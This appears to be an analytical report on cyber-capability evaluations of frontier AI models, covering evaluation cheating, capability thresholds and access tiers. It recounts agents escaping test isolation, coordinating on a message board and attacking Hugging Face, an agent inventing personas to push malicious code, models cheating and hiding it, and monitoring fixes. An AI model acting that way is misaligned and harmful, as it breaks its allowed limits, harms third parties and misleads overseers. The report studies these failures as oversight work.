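Unstated refusals are harder to correct for. When Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declared a flaw unexploitable and stopped, that may have been their actual assessment, or training may have made them quick to produce a reason to stop. An evaluator could get some evidence of which it was by giving them flaws with known exploits and counting how often they still declared the flaws unexploitable.

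### Cheating

AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined for this attempted to cheat in some of its cyber tests without being prompted to. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target, or probed the test software for the answer. All five models were from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating as 14.1%.

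More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training affect cheating more than ability does. AISI found the cheating attempts by having another AI model read each transcript. It checked this monitor against examples that people had identified, but warns that the monitor may miss some cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable way to detect cheating. Models did not consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Checking their written reasoning was not much more reliable, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

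AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes results, and it knows of no published score that a model achieved by cheating. It can't be certain, because reviewers wouldn't find cheating that a model had successfully hidden. AISI also says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a failed attempt to cheat can distort a score, because it takes time the model could have spent on the task.

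ExploitBench relies more on preventing cheating than on judging it. Lee and Brumley closed two loopholes found in early prototypes, and after the runs they searched the transcripts for a fixed list of suspicious actions. They found 19 serious cases of models examining the grader or seeking extra permissions, and two of models trying to write where they weren't allowed. None earned credit. Searching for a fixed list of actions gives the same result every time but can catch only tricks the designers thought of, whereas an AI monitor may recognise new ones.

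The audit covered 615 runs and seems to have left out four of the nine models. Three runs per model at each of 41 flaws would make 1,107 runs for nine models and 615 for five. The missing models are most likely Anthropic's, which include the only one that wrote complete exploits in the main arm. Anthropic's researchers say that Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts of those runs, so this is more a gap in the published figures than a reason to doubt the result.

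OpenAI has tried to measure this tendency by placing tempting targets in the test system around the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. Without its production safeguards, Sol did so in 56% of tests according to one OpenAI post and 48% according to another. Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra may be less reliable in other situations, because OpenAI designed the test after a particular incident and trained its newer models to avoid the behaviour behind it. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's when both models were instructed to evade monitoring.

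### The Hugging Face incident

The incident behind that test began when AI agents tried to cheat on ExploitGym. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the benchmark on several models with its production safeguards off. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but some got around both restrictions, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and attacked outside systems to find the benchmark's answers. Their main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

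OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never meant to release. Agents running on Sol also took part. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that helped investigate, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one of them, and obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging system. Agents running on Sol copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI's first report on the incident (2026) added that the models had used four accounts on four other services. They also got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Modal's technology chief told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the platform itself "was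 not compromised in any way". Agents also gained administrator control of a research cluster within OpenAI, but the company says this did not affect its products or its customers' data.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's designers had accepted that some flaws might not be exploitable. That does little harm if a model just fails, but much more if it keeps trying for days and starts to look for answers elsewhere.

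Most of the agents had already used public code to work out the secret they needed to submit. They continued because the published benchmark also checks whether the model exploited the supplied flaw. OpenAI's internal version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores. That version would have given the agents credit for exploits they had not written and missed the real ones they used against Hugging Face.

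OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack on Hugging Face earlier. In late May, a team noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system the agents had been misusing and restarted its cyber tests without understanding what the agents had been doing there. It did not link the attack to its own models until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

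OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly and requires automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning in any evaluation where a model at Sol's level or above can use tools. Severe alerts now go straight to staff, who must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also rewards models in training for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. (It paused some training while it made these changes.)

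OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing how this incident unfolded, so the replay may overstate how well the monitors would work against something new. The June alert also shows that detection is not enough if staff do not recognise what they are seeing. The rule about pausing within 30 minutes addresses that weakness more directly.

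Outsiders have had only a limited look at the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

The offline version of ExploitGym removes an easy way to look up answers, but OpenAI's July runs were not supposed to have internet access either. The reliability of an offline benchmark therefore depends on how well the evaluator isolates the test environment.

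### AISI's open-internet tests

AISI had a similar problem a few days later in a test where the agents had no restriction to get around. It was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' misuse filters were off. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems.

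AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and its investigation has found no resulting real-world harm. In several cases, however, AISI says only someone's vigilance prevented harm.

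Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Much of the activity also came from a single agent's sustained effort. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way, or to how much the models differ.

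Mistakes in the test contributed here too. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear to the agent to be unsolvable within its scope. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed their training made this unnecessary. But an agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty instructions explain only part of what happened.

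AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a model internet access. It is also adding tighter network controls to its ranges, monitoring that can block an action during the run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. A real attacker can use the internet, so a model tested without it may score lower than it would in a real attack. Giving the agent an offline copy of the tools it is likely to need would make the test somewhat more realistic without putting anyone else at risk.

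### The European Commission's inquiries

These incidents may also affect which tests developers are willing to run. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that by early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

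Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these tests, and some argue that its research exemption applies. If it does not, developers will have a strong legal reason to contain their tests properly. They may also be tempted to run fewer tests with the safeguards off, and would then know less about what their models can do.

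## What developers' capability thresholds say

A developer with test results, however imperfect, has to decide whether they show a dangerous level of ability. Several companies have published the levels at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has unusually detailed wording on cyber attacks. The company has since rated one model above its top threshold and several below it, so readers can compare the wording with actual decisions.

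### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical, for each type of risk it tracks. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical model risks opening a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

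The cyber wording comes down to five clauses.

| Level | What the model does | What the clause turns on | Words with no stated measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, general rule | Removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at larger scale | Any stage of an attack, including help given to people | "bottlenecks" |
| High, first example | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Campaigns | "reasonably hardened" |
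| High, second example | Automates both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations | Discovery and exploit writing together | "operationally relevant" |
| Critical, zero-day condition | Finds zero-days and writes working exploits for them in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention | Discovery and exploit writing together | "functional", "all severity levels", "many", "hardened" |
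| Critical, campaign condition | Devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal | Campaigns | "novel", "hardened" |

OpenAI's High threshold is broader than its two examples, which OpenAI introduces with the word "including". A model that could exploit only N-days would not fit the example about discovery and exploitation, but it could still be High under the general rule, because a shortage of exploit-writing expertise has long held attackers back. A model that coached beginners through attacks without carrying out any itself could also be High. A model that could only find flaws is harder to classify, because it would remove a bottleneck only for attackers who can already write exploits.

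The Critical threshold has no such general rule, so a model must meet one of the two conditions. The zero-day condition requires discovery as well as exploit writing. ExploitBench and ExploitGym supply the flaw, so even a perfect score on both would establish only the exploit-writing part. N-day exploits do not count, no matter how fast the model writes them or how much damage attackers do before people install the patch.

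OpenAI doesn't put a number on "many", the most important word in that condition, so someone has to decide whether three hardened systems are enough, or ten, and whether two browsers count separately. "Functional" is almost as vague, since an exploit that works one time in five might still count. "All severity levels" probably means "up to the most serious", because OpenAI looked for exploits of critical severity when it later checked whether a model was Critical, and it would make little sense to require that the model also exploit trivial flaws.

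The campaign condition depends on the word "novel". OpenAI's two examples of novelty are new zero-days and new methods of controlling compromised machines. On that reading, a model that crossed a well-defended network using stolen passwords would not be Critical, though the harm to the victim would be about the same.

Neither Critical condition mentions evasion or helping people. A model might make thousands of mediocre criminals competent and stay below Critical because each of them still had to guide it. OpenAI presumably expects the High level to cover that case.

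These gaps matter because Critical has the heavier consequence. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In September 2026, its definition of Critical was still almost word for word the 2025 one.

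### A second OpenAI document and the EU's code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It sorts cyber ability into three tiers, and the upper two largely repeat the High and Critical definitions.

The examples beside each tier fill some of the gaps. The middle tier explicitly includes help to people, since it covers models that give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Its examples include long, stealthy campaigns, short, aggressive ones, and operating consistently enough to avoid discovery. OpenAI's rules therefore do mention evasion, but only as an example and in the less prominent document.

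The two documents define serious harm very differently. The governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. But they describe dangerous ability in nearly identical terms. OpenAI can't have derived the same capability threshold from two harm figures hundreds of times apart, so the threshold probably reflects a judgement about attackers' work more than an estimate of damage.

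The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes cyber offence one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The description of that risk adopted by OpenAI lists automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling as separate ways a model could contribute. A company following the list would have a reason to test each of them. The code also calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but the tier descriptions contain no score, count or success rate.

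### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single cyber level, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. The preceding version set a more specific threshold, requiring that the model cut the cost of such attacks by a factor of ten or more. Neither ExploitGym nor a cyber range directly measures how much a model helps attackers. An evaluator would have to compare attackers with and without the model, or ask experts how much work it saves at each stage of an attack, as Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed.

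By contrast, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for cyber attacks when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The third version of the policy, which applied at the time, had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research. Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its decision to restrict access did not stem from the policy, so one of the most prominent release decisions to rest on exploit writing was discretionary.

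Anthropic could act quickly in that case because it used its discretion and didn't first have to argue about whether Firefox without its sandbox was "hardened". But nobody outside the company could have predicted the decision from its published rules, and those rules would have allowed Anthropic to release the model to everyone.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 describes outcomes to prevent. One is the automated takeover of a company-sized network protected according to best practice, such as with up-to-date patches and multi-factor login. Another is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. A third concerns large-scale fraud. Meta's wording is in some ways easier to test than OpenAI's because it gives examples of network protections, requires reliable exploitation, and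 requires the model to act before defenders do, which an evaluator could time. However, Meta's strictest level also requires that the model "uniquely" enable the outcome, which depends partly on what other tools attackers have.

### Numbers for biology but not for cyber

OpenAI assesses indirectly whether a model meets its definitions. It first runs automated tests, some with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a level. Experts can then investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

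OpenAI publishes the scores for biology. One test covers problems in virology experiments, and its threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra scored 56%. It passed the thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level, once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and on none of the four current tests for Critical. OpenAI rated it High.

The cyber part of the same system card has no equivalent figures. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 96.7% on the company's capture-the-flag test exceeded the High threshold, but did not give the threshold. The same card labelled ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro "informational" and did not tie them to either the High or the Critical level. By September, those three were among the main automated tests behind a Critical rating, but people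 outside OpenAI cannot tell what score on any of them would have changed that rating.

OpenAI admits that some of the biology numbers were difficult to set and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra also got the High rating despite missing one of the four High thresholds, so OpenAI doesn't decide the rating by the numbers alone. Their advantage over a word like "many" is that OpenAI chose them before it saw the model's results. If a company defines "many" after a model has succeeded on two targets, with a release date approaching, it will find it easier to choose a convenient definition.

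A fixed cyber score would also have problems, since models have already saturated the capture-the-flag set and ExploitBench. A threshold set on either in the spring would soon have been of little use to OpenAI. OpenAI could instead fix the number and type of hardened targets in advance and use new targets for each model.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High

In July 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and ruled out Critical. The decision rested largely on VulnLMP, an internal test in which the model spent days at a time looking for flaws in widely used, hardened programs, including browsers. A crash counted only as a lead unless the model also produced evidence of real control that a separate checker could confirm.

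Sol found credible memory flaws and turned some of them into exploit primitives, including one from a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to cause a crash. But it never produced a complete exploit without help, and in standard configurations it produced no working exploit of critical severity for any of the programs. OpenAI attributes this mainly to poor "exploit development judgement", including about which leads to pursue at length, rather than to a lack of leads.

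OpenAI's decision between High and Critical therefore depended on exploit writing rather than bug finding. If OpenAI had counted crashes, Sol would have looked much closer to the Critical threshold.

Sol fits the High definition, though only through one of its two examples, the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter. It is a reasonable match for that example because it found and exploited zero-days in Irregular's tests, including one that let read-only users of a widely deployed database change and delete data. Sol fits the other example, about whole attacks, less well. According to OpenAI, Sol finished AISI's range The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, but AISI describes such networks as weakly secured. On Doing Life, a range with anti-virus software on every machine and old protocols switched off, Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three attempts and never finished.

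OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a negative result like the one from VulnLMP is provisional. That result looked less certain after the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents running on Sol took part, using real exploits against a real company without being asked to. The attack resembles the campaign condition at least as closely as any test OpenAI had run.

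Several facts still favour the High rating. An unreleased research model was the main participant, hundreds of agents pooled their work, and OpenAI has not established that Hugging Face's servers were "hardened" in its framework's sense. But OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published less than three weeks after the company traced the attack to its own models, repeats that Sol is High without discussing whether the incident affects the rating. Explaining the rating would have shown readers what the campaign condition excludes.

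### GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical

OpenAI announced in the same post, on 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold. The most important evidence between those dates came from trials that OpenAI's own security specialists supervised.

OpenAI ran Astra in its ordinary coding harness at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 copies of the model as assistants. In the browser trial, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and after 29 hours had a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox and ran code on the computer. The specialists then found that the version Astra had attacked lacked some of the mitigations in the released product. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

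In the other trial OpenAI describes, Astra attacked the core of an operating system in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, it had an exploit that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. An attacker would already need access to the machine to use it. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra had combined several flaws, but wrote in the system card published two days later that it had used one. The result would be a working zero-day exploit in either case.

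These results satisfy most of the zero-day condition. The flaws were new, the exploits worked, and they gave full control of the browser's host computer, which is about as severe as a browser flaw can get. OpenAI reports no repeat rate, so "functional" means that an exploit worked at least once. The results also seem to meet the "without human intervention" requirement. The specialists noticed the missing mitigations and set a new task, but they were correcting their own error, and telling the model that it had attacked the wrong version gave it little help with the new task.

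"Many" has the weakest support. OpenAI refers to several trials on real targets but gives results for only two, so readers cannot calculate a success rate or learn whether Astra failed on others. Two other sets of tests cover a wider range of targets. In Irregular's tests, Astra exploited zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. On Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against 1. The targets were programs that run code, read files or control outgoing network traffic, similar to ones in OpenAI's own systems, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. But OpenAI notes that further layers of protection surround such software in practice, so breaking one program isn't the same as defeating a hardened system.

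OpenAI used different methods to rate Sol and Astra, which complicates the comparison. It rated Sol below Critical because of its results on VulnLMP, then retired that test and relied on benchmarks and supervised trials for Astra. It has not published a supervised trial of Sol under the same conditions. The new method is unlikely to explain the new rating, because Astra did much better than Sol on the tests that both models took, but repeating the browser trial with Sol would have allowed a cleaner comparison.

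OpenAI does not say separately whether Astra met the campaign condition. The closest public test came three months later, on AISI's Zero Energy range. Astra received only a broad goal, had no planted route to follow and built some of its own tools. The network lacked some Windows defences and nobody was defending it, although EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) described the test as involving novel attacks on "a hardened corporate network", which is close to OpenAI's wording.

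Astra would probably have received the same rating on weaker evidence. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, and by early August it could not rule this out for Astra. The supervised trials mainly changed the basis for the rating from precaution to evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold.

### Irregular's "fully hardened targets"

Irregular tested the same model and concluded that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI published that conclusion in the same system card as the browser trial. Irregular's conclusion and the card's account of the trial can both be true.

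In the browser challenge Irregular describes, the browser's content sandbox was off. Astra ran code inside the affected process, but Irregular notes that a complete attack would also have needed to escape the sandbox. In OpenAI's trial, the sandbox was on and Astra escaped it.

OpenAI's trials also concentrated far more effort on each target. Astra had the source code, web access, dozens of assistants and more than a day to work. Irregular spread its effort over 226 challenges and gave the model no public internet access. In at least one challenge, which targeted a phone, the model had to reverse-engineer the software. A model that needs 41 hours and 64 assistants to break a browser could easily fail with less time and help.

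Irregular does not define "fully hardened" in its report, and the phrase may set a higher bar than OpenAI's "hardened". A browser with all its normal mitigations on could count as hardened, but a company might also run it inside extra layers of protection that the browser's makers did not include.

OpenAI's successes show that Astra can break a hardened target, and this remains true despite Irregular's failures on other targets. Those failures are more relevant to whether Astra can break "many" hardened targets, as the threshold requires. Irregular tried a wide range of real products, and if Astra could defeat hardened systems in general, one would expect at least one success. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the targets were fully hardened, which Irregular has not published. If they were the seven challenges in its Elite group, none of which Astra solved, the result would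 be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%, and an attacker with a one-in-three chance against each hardened system would be very dangerous.

I think OpenAI was right to apply the zero-day condition, and that Critical is the more defensible of the two ratings. A reader who takes "many" to mean most hardened systems could accept every published result and still disagree about the rating. Both evaluators could narrow the dispute by listing, for each type of target, which mitigations were on and how long the model worked.

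### Models released since September

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and rated both High in cyber, relying on automated tests. GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already placed below Critical, and GPT-6 Luna did worse. The benchmarks thus acted as an unofficial threshold, since a model that did no better than one already placed below Critical did not need its own trial.

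The table compares these models with the two earlier ones. The new V8 flaws are the 20 recent ones that OpenAI collected to avoid contamination.

| Test | GPT-6 Luna (High) | GPT-6 Sol (High) | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug finding (SEC-bench Pro) | 34.2% | 66.3% | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Exploit writing (ExploitGym) | 11.6% | 22.1% | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Exploit writing (new V8 flaws) | 0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 31.5% |
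| Finding and exploiting (Sandbox Bench) | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

(OpenAI had earlier reported 39.0% for Astra on the new V8 flaws, probably under different settings.)

OpenAI gave the two Sol models the same capability rating and Astra a higher one. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests bug finding, the two Sol models are about 13 points apart, while Astra is only 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, the Sol models are 8 points apart, and Astra is 12 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests with the newest flaws separate Astra most clearly. Scores near the top of SEC-bench Pro may be compressed, but a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have had little reason to put the threshold between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

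OpenAI's High level also covers a wide range of capability. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna are both rated High, although Sol wrote more than twice as many exploits on ExploitGym.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. For biology, it lists tests for both the High and Critical levels. For cyber, it lists tests that inform the Critical assessment and some informational tests, but none for High, which suggests that OpenAI no longer considers that level in doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra was also much faster than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on Zero Energy, so a lower rating would be hard to justify.

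## Which results should trigger which safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public two days after announcing that the model was Critical. Five months earlier, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, although no formal cyber threshold applied to it. Both models could write exploits that their predecessors could not, so the different decisions depended largely on whether each company trusted its safeguards.

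### Anthropic's restricted and public models

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing to give them a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Carlini and colleagues had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. An attacker with the same model could have found many of those flaws before they were fixed.

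By June, Anthropic trusted its safeguards enough to offer one model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers check requests for misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it for security work. Anthropic reports that with the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on tests of exploit writing and wider attacks, though nobody tried to get around the classifiers in those tests.

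Giving users different levels of access to Mythos Preview was probably easier than separating its ability to exploit flaws from its ability to patch them. Carlini and colleagues did not train the model specifically to attack software, and they say the improvements that made it better at exploiting flaws also made it better at patching them.

Three days after the June launch, the US government imposed export controls on both versions. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls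 on 30 June. If Anthropic's account is right, Glasswing's defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks over an ability that anyone could already get from other models.

### OpenAI's precautions and access tiers

Astra was still in development on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also introduced isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Monitors checked the model's reasoning wherever it acted as an agent, including in training, and alerted security staff to risky activity. OpenAI held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra and restarted the main one on 28 August.

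On 10 August, OpenAI split Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general-purpose models for work such as finding flaws and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work and covers exploit writing and penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises someone to attack its systems.

The tiers differ mainly in access to help with attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed a set of advanced requests, such as developing an exploit chain or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol available through Red, completed 95.0%.

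The two models seem much closer in ability. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, while OpenAI has reported 30.3% for Sol. Refusals therefore account for most of the gap in what users get.

In November, OpenAI added a version of Astra for security work and also rated it Critical. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes this version as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws within the scope researchers set. Even Red customers need separate approval to use it.

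### Choosing the trigger

A developer could tie its safeguards to exploit writing against hardened targets, as OpenAI's Critical threshold roughly does. The best reason to do so is that exploit writing has long required scarce experts, and a model can suddenly remove that requirement. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that would let them run code on remote machines, and by the next morning they had a complete, working exploit.

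Exploit-writing ability can also improve suddenly. Mythos Preview's predecessor could hardly write exploits at all, so a developer that waits for a model to succeed against hardened targets may have no time left to prepare. Many victims also run outdated or badly configured software. A model could seriously harm them with N-day exploits, or without any exploits, without ever succeeding against a hardened target.

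Discovery results would give an earlier warning than exploit-writing results, since that predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was already finding serious flaws in Firefox. Maintainers need the extra time because they fix flaws much more slowly than models find them. Poor reports do not seem to be the main reason for the delay, since Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they checked.

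A rule that restricted every model that is good at finding bugs would restrict nearly every leading model and take a useful tool away from the people who fix flaws. Anthropic tries to avoid this by blocking only "high-uplift" discovery, meaning discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. The principle is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody knows how obscure a flaw is until the model has found it.

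The line also moves as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. Tricking a model into finding it just before then would have helped an attacker greatly, but doing so today would not help because every scanner detects the flaw.

Whole campaigns are closer to the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI assesses misuse of Astra at this level because a user can combine permissible requests, across several sessions and accounts, into an attack. Its scenarios include a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions. Checking each request separately could miss an attack split up this way, which is partly why Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days.

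Campaign results would be a poor choice as the only trigger for safeguards, though. Ranges take months to build, and most have had no active defenders. A model that cannot finish one might still write the one exploit a skilled team lacks.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that offensive capability depends on the combination of model, harness and test. They built tools around a very small model (1.2 billion parameters), and the full system found all nine flaws planted in a program of about 550 lines. Without the handwritten search patterns and test inputs, the same model could not trigger any of the flaws and cited the right line of code for only two. The researchers had tuned the system on those nine flaws, so its perfect score is little guide to how it would perform on other software. The fall to zero is more informative because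 it shows that the model contributed almost nothing by itself.

AgentFlow, a study of stronger models, found that the same model's pass rate on 89 tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the harness. A developer that tests its model in a poor harness could therefore miss a dangerous ability.

Riegler and colleagues would require whoever assembles the harness to assess the combined system. Under EU guidance, a person who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the changes use more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a harness uses no training compute.

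A developer cannot test every harness that somebody may build later, and a criminal will ignore a duty to assess one. Riegler and colleagues concede this and agree that developers still need to restrict some models. Their argument therefore works better as a rule for testing than as a trigger for safeguards. A developer should test with the strongest harness and budget it can reasonably assemble, and publish both with the result.

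Another of their experiments concerns reports of bypassed safeguards, like the one that led to the June suspension. An AI judge counted 40% of 225 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but one of the researchers read those responses and found nothing an attacker could use. Three automated graders using a published scoring guide rated between about 2% and 12% of responses harmful. Before restricting a model because of a bypass, a government or developer should check what the bypass gives an attacker beyond existing tools.

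Each safeguard should have its own trigger, because each addresses a different danger. If a model finds flaws that other models miss, software maintainers should get early access to it, even if it cannot exploit those flaws. Strong exploit writing is a reason to block exploit requests from people the developer has not vetted. A model that can run an attack campaign needs monitoring that follows a user across many requests, and perhaps limits on how long it can work unattended.

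### Where access rules draw the line

Anthropic sorts cyber work into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders do the work. The table compares Fable 5's rules with the Daybreak tiers that OpenAI described in November.

| Work | Fable 5 | OpenAI access |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing known flaws | Benign, so allowed | Standard |
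| Finding flaws that other models can find | Low-risk, often allowed | Blue, though ordinary code review needs no approval |
| Finding flaws that other models cannot find | High-risk, so blocked | Blue for discovery, Red for advanced research |
| Writing exploits | High-risk, so blocked | Red |
| Penetration testing | High-risk, so blocked | Red |
| Evading detection | Prohibited, so blocked | No tier lists it |

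Both companies draw the main line between finding flaws and writing exploits. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and reports it responsibly. A model that writes exploits automatically would let attackers use the same reports and the patches that follow. Anthropic accepts that security professionals write exploits every day, but expects to keep blocking this work on Fable 5 until it can better identify legitimate users.

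Anthropic's rule on evasion is stricter because evasion appears so often in real attacks, although the company acknowledges that defenders regularly practise it too. Evaluators have measured evasion much less than exploit writing, so there is little evidence about one of the abilities in Anthropic's strictest category.

These rules hinder defenders, who use exploits to confirm flaws and decide which to fix first. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. A maintainer with that backlog would know to start with the 948. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited only 166 in the same harness, so a maintainer who relied on Sol would have missed evidence that at least 782 others were exploitable. GPT-6 Cyber's results also showed that 30 known issues were more serious than earlier reports had suggested.

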